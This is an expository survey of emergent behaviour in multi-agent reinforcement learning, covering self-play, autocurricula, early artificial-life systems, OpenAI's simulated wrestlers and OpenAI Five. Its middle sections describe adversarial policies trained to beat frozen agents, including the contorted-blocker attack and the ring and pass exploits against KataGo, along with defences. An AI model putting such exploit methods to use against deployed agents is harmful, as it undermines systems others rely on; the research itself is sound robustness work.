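# Emergent behaviour in multiagent environments, from OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek to populations of AI agents

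## Self-play, autocurricula and where the ideas came from

In multi-agent learning, several AI programs learn at the same time in a shared environment, so what each program learns depends on what the others do. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used such environments to look for emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that nobody programmed or specified in the programs' goal. They have looked for it in board games, simulated wrestling and video games, and recently in groups of programs that run on large language models.

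Researchers hope that several agents learning together, with a simple goal and a rich enough environment, will develop skills that no one specified. The usual alternative, as Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues explain in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), is to write down each task and train a program on it. Writing tasks takes a lot of work, and a program that has solved its task has little left to learn. Organisms on Earth evolved without anyone writing tasks for them, because they competed and each successful adaptation changed the problem that their neighbours had to solve. Baker and colleagues think that competing agents in a rich simulated world might eventually acquire an unbounded number of skills that matter to people. Their own hide-and-seek agents went through six stages of strategy, which is impressive but far from unbounded.

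### How an agent learns by playing

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern work, the policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. An episode is one complete play of a game, from start to reset.

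Reward often comes late. A backgammon player, for example, makes dozens of moves before learning whether they were any good. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the problem of working out which moves deserve the credit or blame as temporal credit assignment. The standard remedy is a value function, a network that estimates the future reward from any given position. If the estimate jumps after a move, the move was probably good, and the algorithm can reinforce it without waiting for the game to finish.

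OpenAI's experiments from 2017 onwards mostly rely on one reinforcement-learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). They designed it to prevent a failure that can occur when a batch of recorded play is reused for several rounds of updates. The batch came from the old policy, and repeated updates on it can change the new policy so much that performance collapses. PPO takes the ratio of each recorded action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if the old policy chose a move 10% of the time and the move turned out better than the value function predicted, raising its probability to 12% improves the training score, but raising it further on the same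 batch brings no additional improvement.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. The second average was pulled down by one task on which the trained policy did far worse than random.

None of this settles whom the agent should play against. Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, and its main attraction is that the opponents are always about the right strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show why strength matters, using the Elo rating system from chess. (A zero-sum game is one in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.) Under Elo, the chance that player v beats player w is

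P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where f gives each player's rating and α is a positive constant. The curve is S-shaped. When v is far stronger than w, v sits on the flat top of the S, where a slightly better policy and a slightly worse one both win nearly every game. The results then carry almost no information about which way to change the weights. Two evenly matched copies sit on the steep middle part.

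Pollack and Blair (1998) observed this in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, where they trained backgammon networks against fixed opponents of several strengths. Networks facing a weak opponent learned quickly and then slowed down, while those facing a strong one learned very slowly until they began to win a fair share of games. Networks that played the current champion, which improved along with them, outperformed all the others. Each curve averages only four runs, but the pattern matches the prediction from the Elo argument.

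### The problem problem

Matching opponents by strength is convenient, but *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto from DeepMind, makes a much larger claim about where hard problems come from. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to many different environments, then making an agent more intelligent takes a steady supply of new environments. People have to build them, and the work resembles designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck "the problem problem".

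Their illustration is a solitaire game on a 19-by-19 grid, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner that has found it has nothing more to learn from the game. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same and the aim has barely changed, so all the extra difficulty comes from the other player, without a designer having to add it.

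An autocurriculum is the general version of this, a sequence of new challenges that adapting agents create for one another. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to help a program learn, and "auto" means that no researcher arranges them. In the manifesto, a challenge is any change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives, including a change for the better. For example, an animal that drifts to an empty island may find that a way of foraging that failed on the crowded mainland now works.

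An agent has to learn both which strategy to pick and how to carry it out as a series of elementary movements. When an opponent switches strategy, the best reply changes, and the agent must learn the movements that the new reply requires. This may help it escape a mediocre habit that it would otherwise have kept permanently.

Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". In textbook reinforcement learning, exploring and exploiting are a trade-off, because the agent must sometimes try an action that looks inferior in case it turns out better than expected. In an autocurriculum, the agent can keep doing what currently looks best and still meet new situations, because the other agents have changed.

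Leibo and colleagues sort challenges by origin. Exogenous challenges come from outside, from rivals at the same level, and produce arms races, while endogenous challenges come from inside a group whose members' interests diverge. In a fishery open to anyone, for example, each crew gains by catching more, so the stock collapses, and one crew's restraint would make too little difference to save it. The group can respond with a rule, such as a penalty for overfishing, but each member would rather leave enforcement to others. The rule therefore creates a second dilemma, whose solution may create a third. Leibo and colleagues see this regress as a possible source of ever larger challenges, just as arms races are.

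The argument is attractive, but it rests mostly on analogies with biology and on other people's experiments. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity to solve the problem problem, and answer, "Perhaps not." Other animals have also lived through arms races, without accumulating inventions as humans have. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans differ because their exceptionally long cultural memory keeps old solutions available while people build new ones on top of them.

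### Going round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case of what goes wrong without memory. Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1:

| Choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that trains by self-play against only its latest version can end up back where it started. In rock-paper-scissors, if version 1 always plays rock, version 2 learns the best reply, paper. Version 3 then learns scissors, and version 4 learns rock, which makes it identical to version 1. Each version beat the one before it, so a chart of wins against the previous version would show uninterrupted success.

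Balduzzi and colleagues trace the failure to self-play's assumption that an agent which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption holds in a transitive game, where each player v has a single strength rating f(v) and its payoff against w is the difference in ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In a purely cyclic game, every player's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses to others, as in the last column of the table. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class of symmetric two-player zero-sum games is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few real games are purely one or the other. In a mixed game, an agent can get stronger overall while also cycling between strategies, and its record against its latest copy does not distinguish improvement from cycling.

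Training against older opponents helps, as the same table shows. For example, consider an agent that has played rock and then paper, and now trains equally against both versions. Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, so it averages 0. Paper draws with itself and beats rock, so it averages +½, and the agent stays with paper. As more paper-playing versions accumulate in the archive, scissors eventually becomes the best reply and the agent switches. Each such stretch tends to last longer than the one before, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the archive approach one third each. Every choice averages 0 against that mixture, so a player who picks at random from it cannot lose on average to any opponent, even though each version can be beaten on its own.

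In richer games, training against older opponents also guards against forgetting. Leibo and colleagues note that if a new generation loses the ability to beat an old one, long-abandoned strategies can work again, so successful self-play systems generally train against as large and varied a set of past policies as they can. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the idea on two strongly cyclic games about dividing limited resources between contests. Methods that trained new agents against a weighted mixture of the whole population did far better than plain self-play. Giving every member equal weight worked about as well as weighting them by Nash equilibrium, the mixture that no opponent can beat on average.

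Forgetting is sometimes harmless. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, rediscovered several standard corner sequences that human players use, and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Playing against older opponents can stop an agent from getting worse, but whether it can find new strategies depends on the game. Chess and Go have so many possible strategies that self-play kept finding new ones, while rock-paper-scissors has only three, however many past opponents are archived.

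### Evolving programs and a backgammon player

Self-play is much older than the vocabulary used to describe it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used it in 1959, and Donald Michie's noughts-and-crosses learner in 1961. Pollack and Blair recount that the field later largely abandoned the approach. Programs that played themselves tended to develop eccentric strategies that looked clever but fared badly against experts.

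The first striking results came from artificial life, a field that breeds programs by mutation and selection. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray placed in it a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying errors made some of the descendants different, and the system began removing programs when the memory filled up. Programs that copied themselves more often left more descendants, although Tierra gave them no score to maximise.

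Parasites appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions of running time. A change to a single bit could produce one. The ancestor program had a short marker pattern at its end and another at the start of its copying routine. The mutation turned the second pattern into the first, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced an offspring of that length, without the copying routine. The offspring could still reproduce if a complete program lay nearby, because Tierra let it run that program's copying routine.

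Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites followed, which captured a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead, driving the parasites extinct. In the uniform population that remained, Ray found programs that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and later cheats that exploited this cooperation. This is among the clearest examples of an autocurriculum, and it came 28 years before the manifesto.

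Polyworld, from 1994, gave its inhabitants bodies, colour vision and small neural networks. Yaeger reports several recurring "species" in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. Frenetic joggers ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, which was enough in a world that wrapped around at its edges. Indolent cannibals stayed beside their relatives, mating with them, killing them and eating them. They did well in early versions, where parents could produce offspring to eat without using any energy, and became rare once Yaeger fixed this. Later populations fled from attackers, sought out food and followed one another. The evidence is mostly what Yaeger saw on screen, and the foraging and following appeared in only one simulation.

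The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows contests that Karl Sims ran in 1994 between simulated creatures whose bodies and behaviour evolved together. Two creatures made of jointed blocks started on either side of a cube and had eight simulated seconds to get control of it. Some lineages evolved to reach the cube and then push the opponent away or cover the cube with their bodies, and the opposing lineage sometimes evolved a counter-strategy. In other runs, one side found a good method early and the other never caught up. Most creatures behaved much the same way whatever their opponent did, so adaptation happened more between generations than within a contest. Sims also kept a reel of outtakes in which the creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat.

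TD-Gammon brought self-play back to learning by reward. Tesauro's network started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides, and its first games could last thousands of moves. Tesauro gave one version only the positions of the pieces. After 200,000 games it played at a strong intermediate level, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from records of expert games. The versions that challenged champions also used Neurogammon's hand-made descriptions of important features of a position, though people sometimes remember TD-Gammon as a world-class player that taught itself from nothing. Version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

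TD-Gammon changed how people play backgammon. For 30 years experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", a risky advance of a single piece. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured moving one of the rear pieces instead. A few leading players tried this move and won tournaments, and slotting almost disappeared from competition.

Pollack and Blair replaced TD-Gammon's learning algorithm with a very crude one. They added random noise to a champion network's weights, played the altered copy against the champion, and, if the copy won convincingly, moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards it. After 100,000 generations the champion won 40% of its games against a moderately good public program. That is well below TD-Gammon's standard, but far better than one would expect from so simple a method. Pollack and Blair gave most of the credit to self-play and to backgammon itself, which suggests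 that a method's success may depend heavily on its environment. The dice push the players into varied positions, whereas two copies playing a game without chance can settle into a small part of it and never learn the rest. Tesauro made the same point, citing self-play failures in checkers and Go. Pollack and Blair added that a backgammon lead can change hands until late in the game, unlike a lead in Monopoly, which tends to grow.

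### Two senses of "emergent"

Ray wanted artificial organisms to evolve structures "not designed-in or preconceived by the creator". The phrase combines two conditions. Behaviour is emergent in a weak sense if neither the program nor the reward specified it, and in a stronger sense if the designers also failed to predict it.

Baker and colleagues count crude running and chasing as the first emergent phase of hide-and-seek, but it is emergent only in the weak sense, since anybody would expect it. They had assumed that the fourth phase would be the last and were surprised when two more followed, so those two meet the stronger test. Much of Tierra also meets it. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had "no idea" the system would produce all those types.

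The stronger sense makes for better stories, but it depends on the observer as much as on the system, because a behaviour that astonished the first team to see it will surprise nobody who repeats the experiment. The weak sense is more stable, but applying it requires a careful list of what the designers put in. Polyworld's creatures, for example, had a neuron reserved for fighting, so the ability to fight was built in. Evolution determined how often they fought, and Yaeger saw aggression rise and fall in waves within populations.

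## OpenAI's simulated wrestlers, and the opponents later trained to beat self-play agents

In 2017 OpenAI moved self-play from board games to simulated bodies. A backgammon program picks from a list of legal moves, but a simulated wrestler has to control the force at every joint continuously and stand up before it can compete. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) asked whether very simple contests could teach such a body difficult skills.

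The experiments used a physics simulator and two types of body. The "ant" has four legs and eight powered joints, while the humanoid has 17 powered joints. Each agent observed its own joints, the forces on its body, and its opponent's position and joint angles. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and each tries to reach a goal behind its opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent runs for a line and the other tries to block it. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of a round ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out.

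The winner usually received 1000 points and the loser lost 1000. Both agents lost 1000 points if a sumo bout was drawn, so stalling was no better than losing. Bansal and colleagues also gave a successful goalkeeper 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing, because this made the saves look more realistic. The goalkeeping was therefore not entirely emergent, even in the weak sense.

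### Learning to stand, then to wrestle

An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and has practically no chance of kicking a ball past a goalkeeper, so it would hardly ever receive the reward for winning. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a second reward, paid at every step, for such things as moving forward, staying upright and getting closer to the goal. They then faded it out. The reward at step t was

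r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) R_t,

where s_t is the movement reward, R_t is the result of the contest (zero until the last step), and α_t falls steadily from 1 to 0. The movement reward typically lasted for only the first 10% to 15% of training.

To test how much phasing out the movement reward mattered, the researchers also trained agents that kept it throughout. These lost clearly to the agents that were eventually rewarded only for results. The sumo wrestlers that kept the movement reward had learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and one kicker carried the ball along instead of kicking it, which a competent goalkeeper easily stopped. The winning agents therefore learned mostly from competition, but only after a reward designed by a person had got them started.

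The choice of opponent mattered as well. When agents always faced the newest version of their opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, much as in some of Sims's contests between evolved creatures. Bansal and colleagues tried drawing opponents at random from longer stretches of the past, then matched the resulting sumo wrestlers against one another. The table gives each one's average share of wins (many bouts were draws):

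| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version was the worst choice for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice differed. Bansal and colleagues suspect that very old versions of the humanoid are useless opponents because they fall over by themselves, whereas even an ant that moves at random is hard to beat in a small ring. They compared only one agent for each way of choosing opponents, so some of the differences may be due to luck. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) still trains partly against its own past versions, to expose it to varied and possibly flawed play.

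Blockers learned to raise an arm to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. Humanoid wrestlers took a stable stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right in front of the ball, apparently to mislead the goalkeeper. The rewards did not specify any of these movements, and different training runs often produced different ones.

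Bansal and colleagues also ran an early test of transfer, meaning whether skills learned in one environment help in another. They put a humanoid wrestler alone in the ring, set its opponent inputs to zero, and hit it with gusts of wind, which it had not experienced in training. They compared it with a humanoid that had learned to walk by itself. The wrestler lasted 372 steps on average under the weakest gusts and 123 under the strongest, while the walker lasted 179 and 95. The comparison somewhat favours the wrestler, because opponents had shoved it throughout training and the walker had never been shoved, but the wrestler's balance did not depend on facing an opponent.

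With long training, agents adapted to the habits of their particular opponent and did worse against opponents from other training runs. Bansal and colleagues responded by training three policies together and choosing opponents from past and present versions of all three. This clearly improved the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the ants.

### Invented signals and a critic that sees everyone

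Igor Mordatch, one of the wrestling researchers, also worked on two related projects that year. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) gave agents goals in a shared world and meaningless symbols to send one another. The agents developed a simple code with a consistent vocabulary and word order. When they could not send symbols, they pointed at things or guided one another.

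The code was compositional: the meaning of a message came from the meanings of its parts, as in "red square". Such a code can describe things that nobody has mentioned before. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) reports a question-and-answer game in which most conditions did not produce a compositional code. With 64 symbols each, two agents answered every familiar case correctly but got only 25.6% of new cases fully right. Under tighter restrictions a compositional code did appear, and the score on new cases rose to 74.4%. Because success at the task does not guarantee a useful language, researchers in the later work that Mordatch and Abbeel helped to start had to ask which pressures produce one.

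The other project addressed a basic difficulty of learning alongside other agents. An agent may repeat an action in what looks like the same situation and get a different result because another agent has changed its policy. Its value function then has to predict rewards that depend on things the agent cannot observe. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a value function, or "critic", that takes in the observations and actions of all the agents, while the policy takes in only its own agent's observations. The critic is used only to judge actions during training, so the finished agent can act without private information about the others.

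*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that few people still use the original algorithm, but the idea of a centralised critic has spread widely. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes a version of PPO built around one, and Baker and colleagues used one to train their hide-and-seek agents. Bansal and colleagues trained their wrestlers without a centralised critic, and averaged out the noise by collecting 409,600 steps of experience for each round of updates.

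### Winning by lying down

OpenAI released the trained wrestlers. Two years later, in *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze each agent so that it could no longer learn, and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. They call the frozen agent the victim and the new opponent the adversary.

Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-player problem, because the victim becomes a fixed part of the environment. The adversary had no access to the victim's network and learned only by playing against the victim. Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

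In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal blocker from the OpenAI release. It never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over too, without being touched. The test counted any failure to cross the line as a win for the blocker, whereas Bansal and colleagues had rewarded a blocker only if it was still standing. This difference doesn't explain the runner's failure, because the runner had lost 1000 points in training whenever it didn't get across.

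Perhaps the runner simply had no idea what to do about an unfamiliar opponent. To check, Gleave and colleagues tried an opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Each won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough. (In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50% against some victims, so the result is less clean there.)

In a second control, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing its observed position with a typical starting position. This raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but the blind runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, rather than through physical contact. Activity recorded in the victims' networks fits this explanation, since it was even further from normal against adversaries than against random opponents.

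The attack had limits. In the sumo game, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim toppled over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two others, less than normal opponents did. The attack did much worse against ants. Gleave and colleagues link this to an ant adversary having fewer joint positions to vary (15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid), though a four-legged body is also harder to unbalance.

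Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker, but mixing in normal games mostly prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner, and the new ones won at least as often as the first had. They had to change their method to a recognisable form of blocking, lying where the runner would trip over them.

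### A superhuman Go program

The wrestlers were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

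Wang and colleagues started the adversary from random weights and trained it against frozen versions of KataGo, beginning with weak early ones. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not read the weights. It soon learned to exploit the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. The adversary would then pass too, ending the game with itself ahead on a technicality. It won 99.9% of games this way. Players could fairly call that a loophole, so Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass when passing could still make it lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

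They repeated the attack against the patched program and this time found a weakness in how it played Go. The new adversary played so that KataGo built a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99% until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo a little, but even at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

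Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by being better at Go in general. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games and, with no computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

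### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it beat a May 2023 version of KataGo in 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence over a longer period and tried two more. In the first of their own, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced the type of network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer,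 a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their main results were:

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
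| KataGo after nine rounds | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This weakness was new, but most successful attacks were still rings, with small changes in their size and the stones inside them. KataGo's network apparently had to learn each variety separately, whereas a person who understands one ring can handle the others without much trouble.

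The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds it could beat every earlier adversary in the series, and the separately trained one hardly ever won once KataGo searched more deeply. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network succeeded only 27% of the time when KataGo had 65,536 visits. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a full defence might eventually be possible if attacks can be generated with less computing power. They also suspect that self-play itself is the common cause, because changing the network did not remove the problem.

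According to KataGo's website, its main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger than all its earlier networks. Nobody appears to have published a serious attempt to attack them. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built is a reason not to assume the new design is safe, but it was a much weaker player.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). He won the deciding game by calm territorial play, without forming a ring. Before the match, Shin had said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as quoted by Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. By contrast, the expert on Wang's team used a trick to beat an older KataGo after giving it nine stones. The trick was still remembered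 in August, when the Chinese champion Ke Jie told a livestream audience that the way to beat the best Go programs is to play like an idiot, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), though his remark is not a test of the current networks.

### Why a high rating misses this

An Elo rating summarises an agent's results against the opponents it has met, and under the Elo formula the odds of winning multiply along a chain of players. Suppose the Go adversary beats an amateur once in 10 games, and the amateur beats KataGo once in 1,000. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, so the formula gives the adversary about one win in 9,000 against KataGo. The adversary actually won 97% of its games against KataGo. The three players form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, which cannot be represented by giving each player a single rating.

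Some theorists had expected such cycles to fade in games like Go as the players improved. That may be true among players who are all trying to play well, as those in a typical rating pool are. KataGo's rating games use a variety of its networks, partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the project warns on its website that the ratings may still be somewhat inflated because the networks play only one another. Adding a single exploiter to the pool would not correct this much, because an agent that wins 60% of its games against 99 opponents and 3% against the hundredth still averages 59.4%.

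Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could win beyond the game's fair result. In theory, self-play can reduce it to zero. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, where the archive of past versions comes to include every possible strategy and the learner always finds the best reply. The wrestlers had also trained against random old versions of their opponents, but none of those versions lay on the ground in the particular way that made the wrestlers lose. A learner that improves in small steps may never reach such a strategy. An incomplete ring attack is bad play in Go, so a copy of KataGo that began to try one against an equal opponent would lose and learn to stop.

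Some weakness is expected, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go. It is more troubling that an opponent could find one with a fraction of the original training compute. Attackers can practise in the same way against any agent deployed with fixed weights, as a few human teams showed by beating OpenAI Five repeatedly. DeepMind's league training for StarCraft tries to find such weaknesses earlier by including agents trained to exploit the others.

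Researchers now use exploiters as a routine test. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest-rated agent from each of several training methods, freezes it and trains a PPO opponent against it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters trained against successive versions of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker won less and less as its self-play went on, so self-play can reduce exploitability as well as raise ratings. But such a test gives only a lower limit on exploitability, because a better exploiter might still succeed. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring.

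## OpenAI Five: training a Dota 2 team by self-play

Unlike the wrestlers and KataGo, which each faced one opponent without teammates, OpenAI Five controlled a whole team in the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019 with the same two methods used for the wrestlers, PPO and self-play. It was the first AI system to beat the reigning world champions of an esport. OpenAI also added a great deal by hand, so working out which of the system's skills emerged takes some care.

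### The game and the parts left out

Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a "hero", a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base, the Ancient. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Towers guard the lanes, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps constantly march along them, attacking whatever they meet. Players kill creeps and enemy heroes to earn gold, which buys items, and experience, which improves their heroes' abilities. By the end of a game, a hero that could barely kill one creep at the start may kill a crowd with one blow.

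A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, so each hero took around 20,000 actions per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of actions available at a typical step between 8,000 and 80,000, depending on the hero. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings, and has to guess what the enemy is doing elsewhere.

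OpenAI had already built a program that beat several top professionals at the one-against-one version of the game, as OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports. The team game was much harder, and OpenAI Five only ever played a restricted version of it. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and none of the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought its items, chose which abilities to improve, decided which items to hold in reserve, and steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop. Berner and colleagues think the agent could have learned to do these tasks better than the scripts, but it was already winning with the scripts.

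The limit on heroes mattered more than one of OpenAI's tests suggests. In early training, learning was only about 20% slower with a pool of 80 heroes than with 17. But OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that when it tried to expand the pool to 25 for the championship match, play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players. The play was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time, and OpenAI did not find out why progress was slow.

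### Five copies of one network

Five copies of a single neural network, with about 159 million weights, each controlled one of the team's five heroes. Most of the weights belonged to an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The agent needed this memory to keep track of things it could no longer see, such as an enemy who had walked out of sight. Each copy had its own memory and an input indicating which hero it controlled. Their other inputs were nearly identical, since teammates in Dota 2 share what they see.

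At every step, the agent received about 16,000 numbers directly from the game, such as the health and position of each unit, which the network condensed into a single vector. A human player has to click around the map and menus to find much of this information. The agent's reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, a little faster than the typical human time of about 250.

In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. This is true in that they could not send messages, unlike the agents of Mordatch and Abbeel, but the final design combined part of the processed observations across all five copies before each one chose its action. The heroes also shared weights and a view of the game, so they were less independent than five human players.

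### Which opponents to keep

The current agent played 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against past versions, to guard against forgetting. OpenAI Five used a rule that adjusted the choice of past opponents during training, whereas Bansal and colleagues had fixed in advance how far back to look for them.

Every ten rounds of training, the system added a copy of the current agent to an archive. Each archived version i had a score q_i, and its chance of selection, p_i, was proportional to e^(q_i). A new version started with the highest score in the archive. If an archived version beat the current agent, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score fell:

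q_i ← q_i − η / (N p_i),

where N is the number of versions in the archive and η is 0.01. With 100 equally likely versions, p_i is 0.01, so one defeat lowers the score by 0.01 and makes that version about 1% less likely to play again.

The update divides by p_i because opponents that are picked more often have more chances to lose. If the current agent beats version i with probability w, the expected fall in that version's score per game is p_i × w × η/(N p_i) = wη/N. This depends on how likely the version is to lose when it plays, but not on how often it is picked. Versions that can still win therefore stay in use, while the others are picked less and less.

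Berner and colleagues plotted each past version's chance of being selected as an opponent at several points in early training. When the agent was improving quickly, recent versions had almost all the probability. Later, much older versions were also likely to be selected, because progress had slowed and they were still competitive. The archive contained only the agent's own past versions and, unlike DeepMind's StarCraft league, no exploiters.

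### Rewards for gold, towers and staying alive

If winning were the only reward, the agent would have to wait 20,000 steps to learn whether any of its actions had helped. OpenAI therefore rewarded many things that experienced players consider good. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
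| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | The hero that gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |

Killing an enemy hero carried a small penalty of 0.6, but the gold and experience from the kill were worth much more. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two teams could not both gain reward by, say, collecting gold without fighting. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes earn far more late in the game. After half an hour, 1,000 gold was worth about 1.3 instead of 6.

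Unlike the wrestlers' movement reward, these detailed rewards remained until the end of training.

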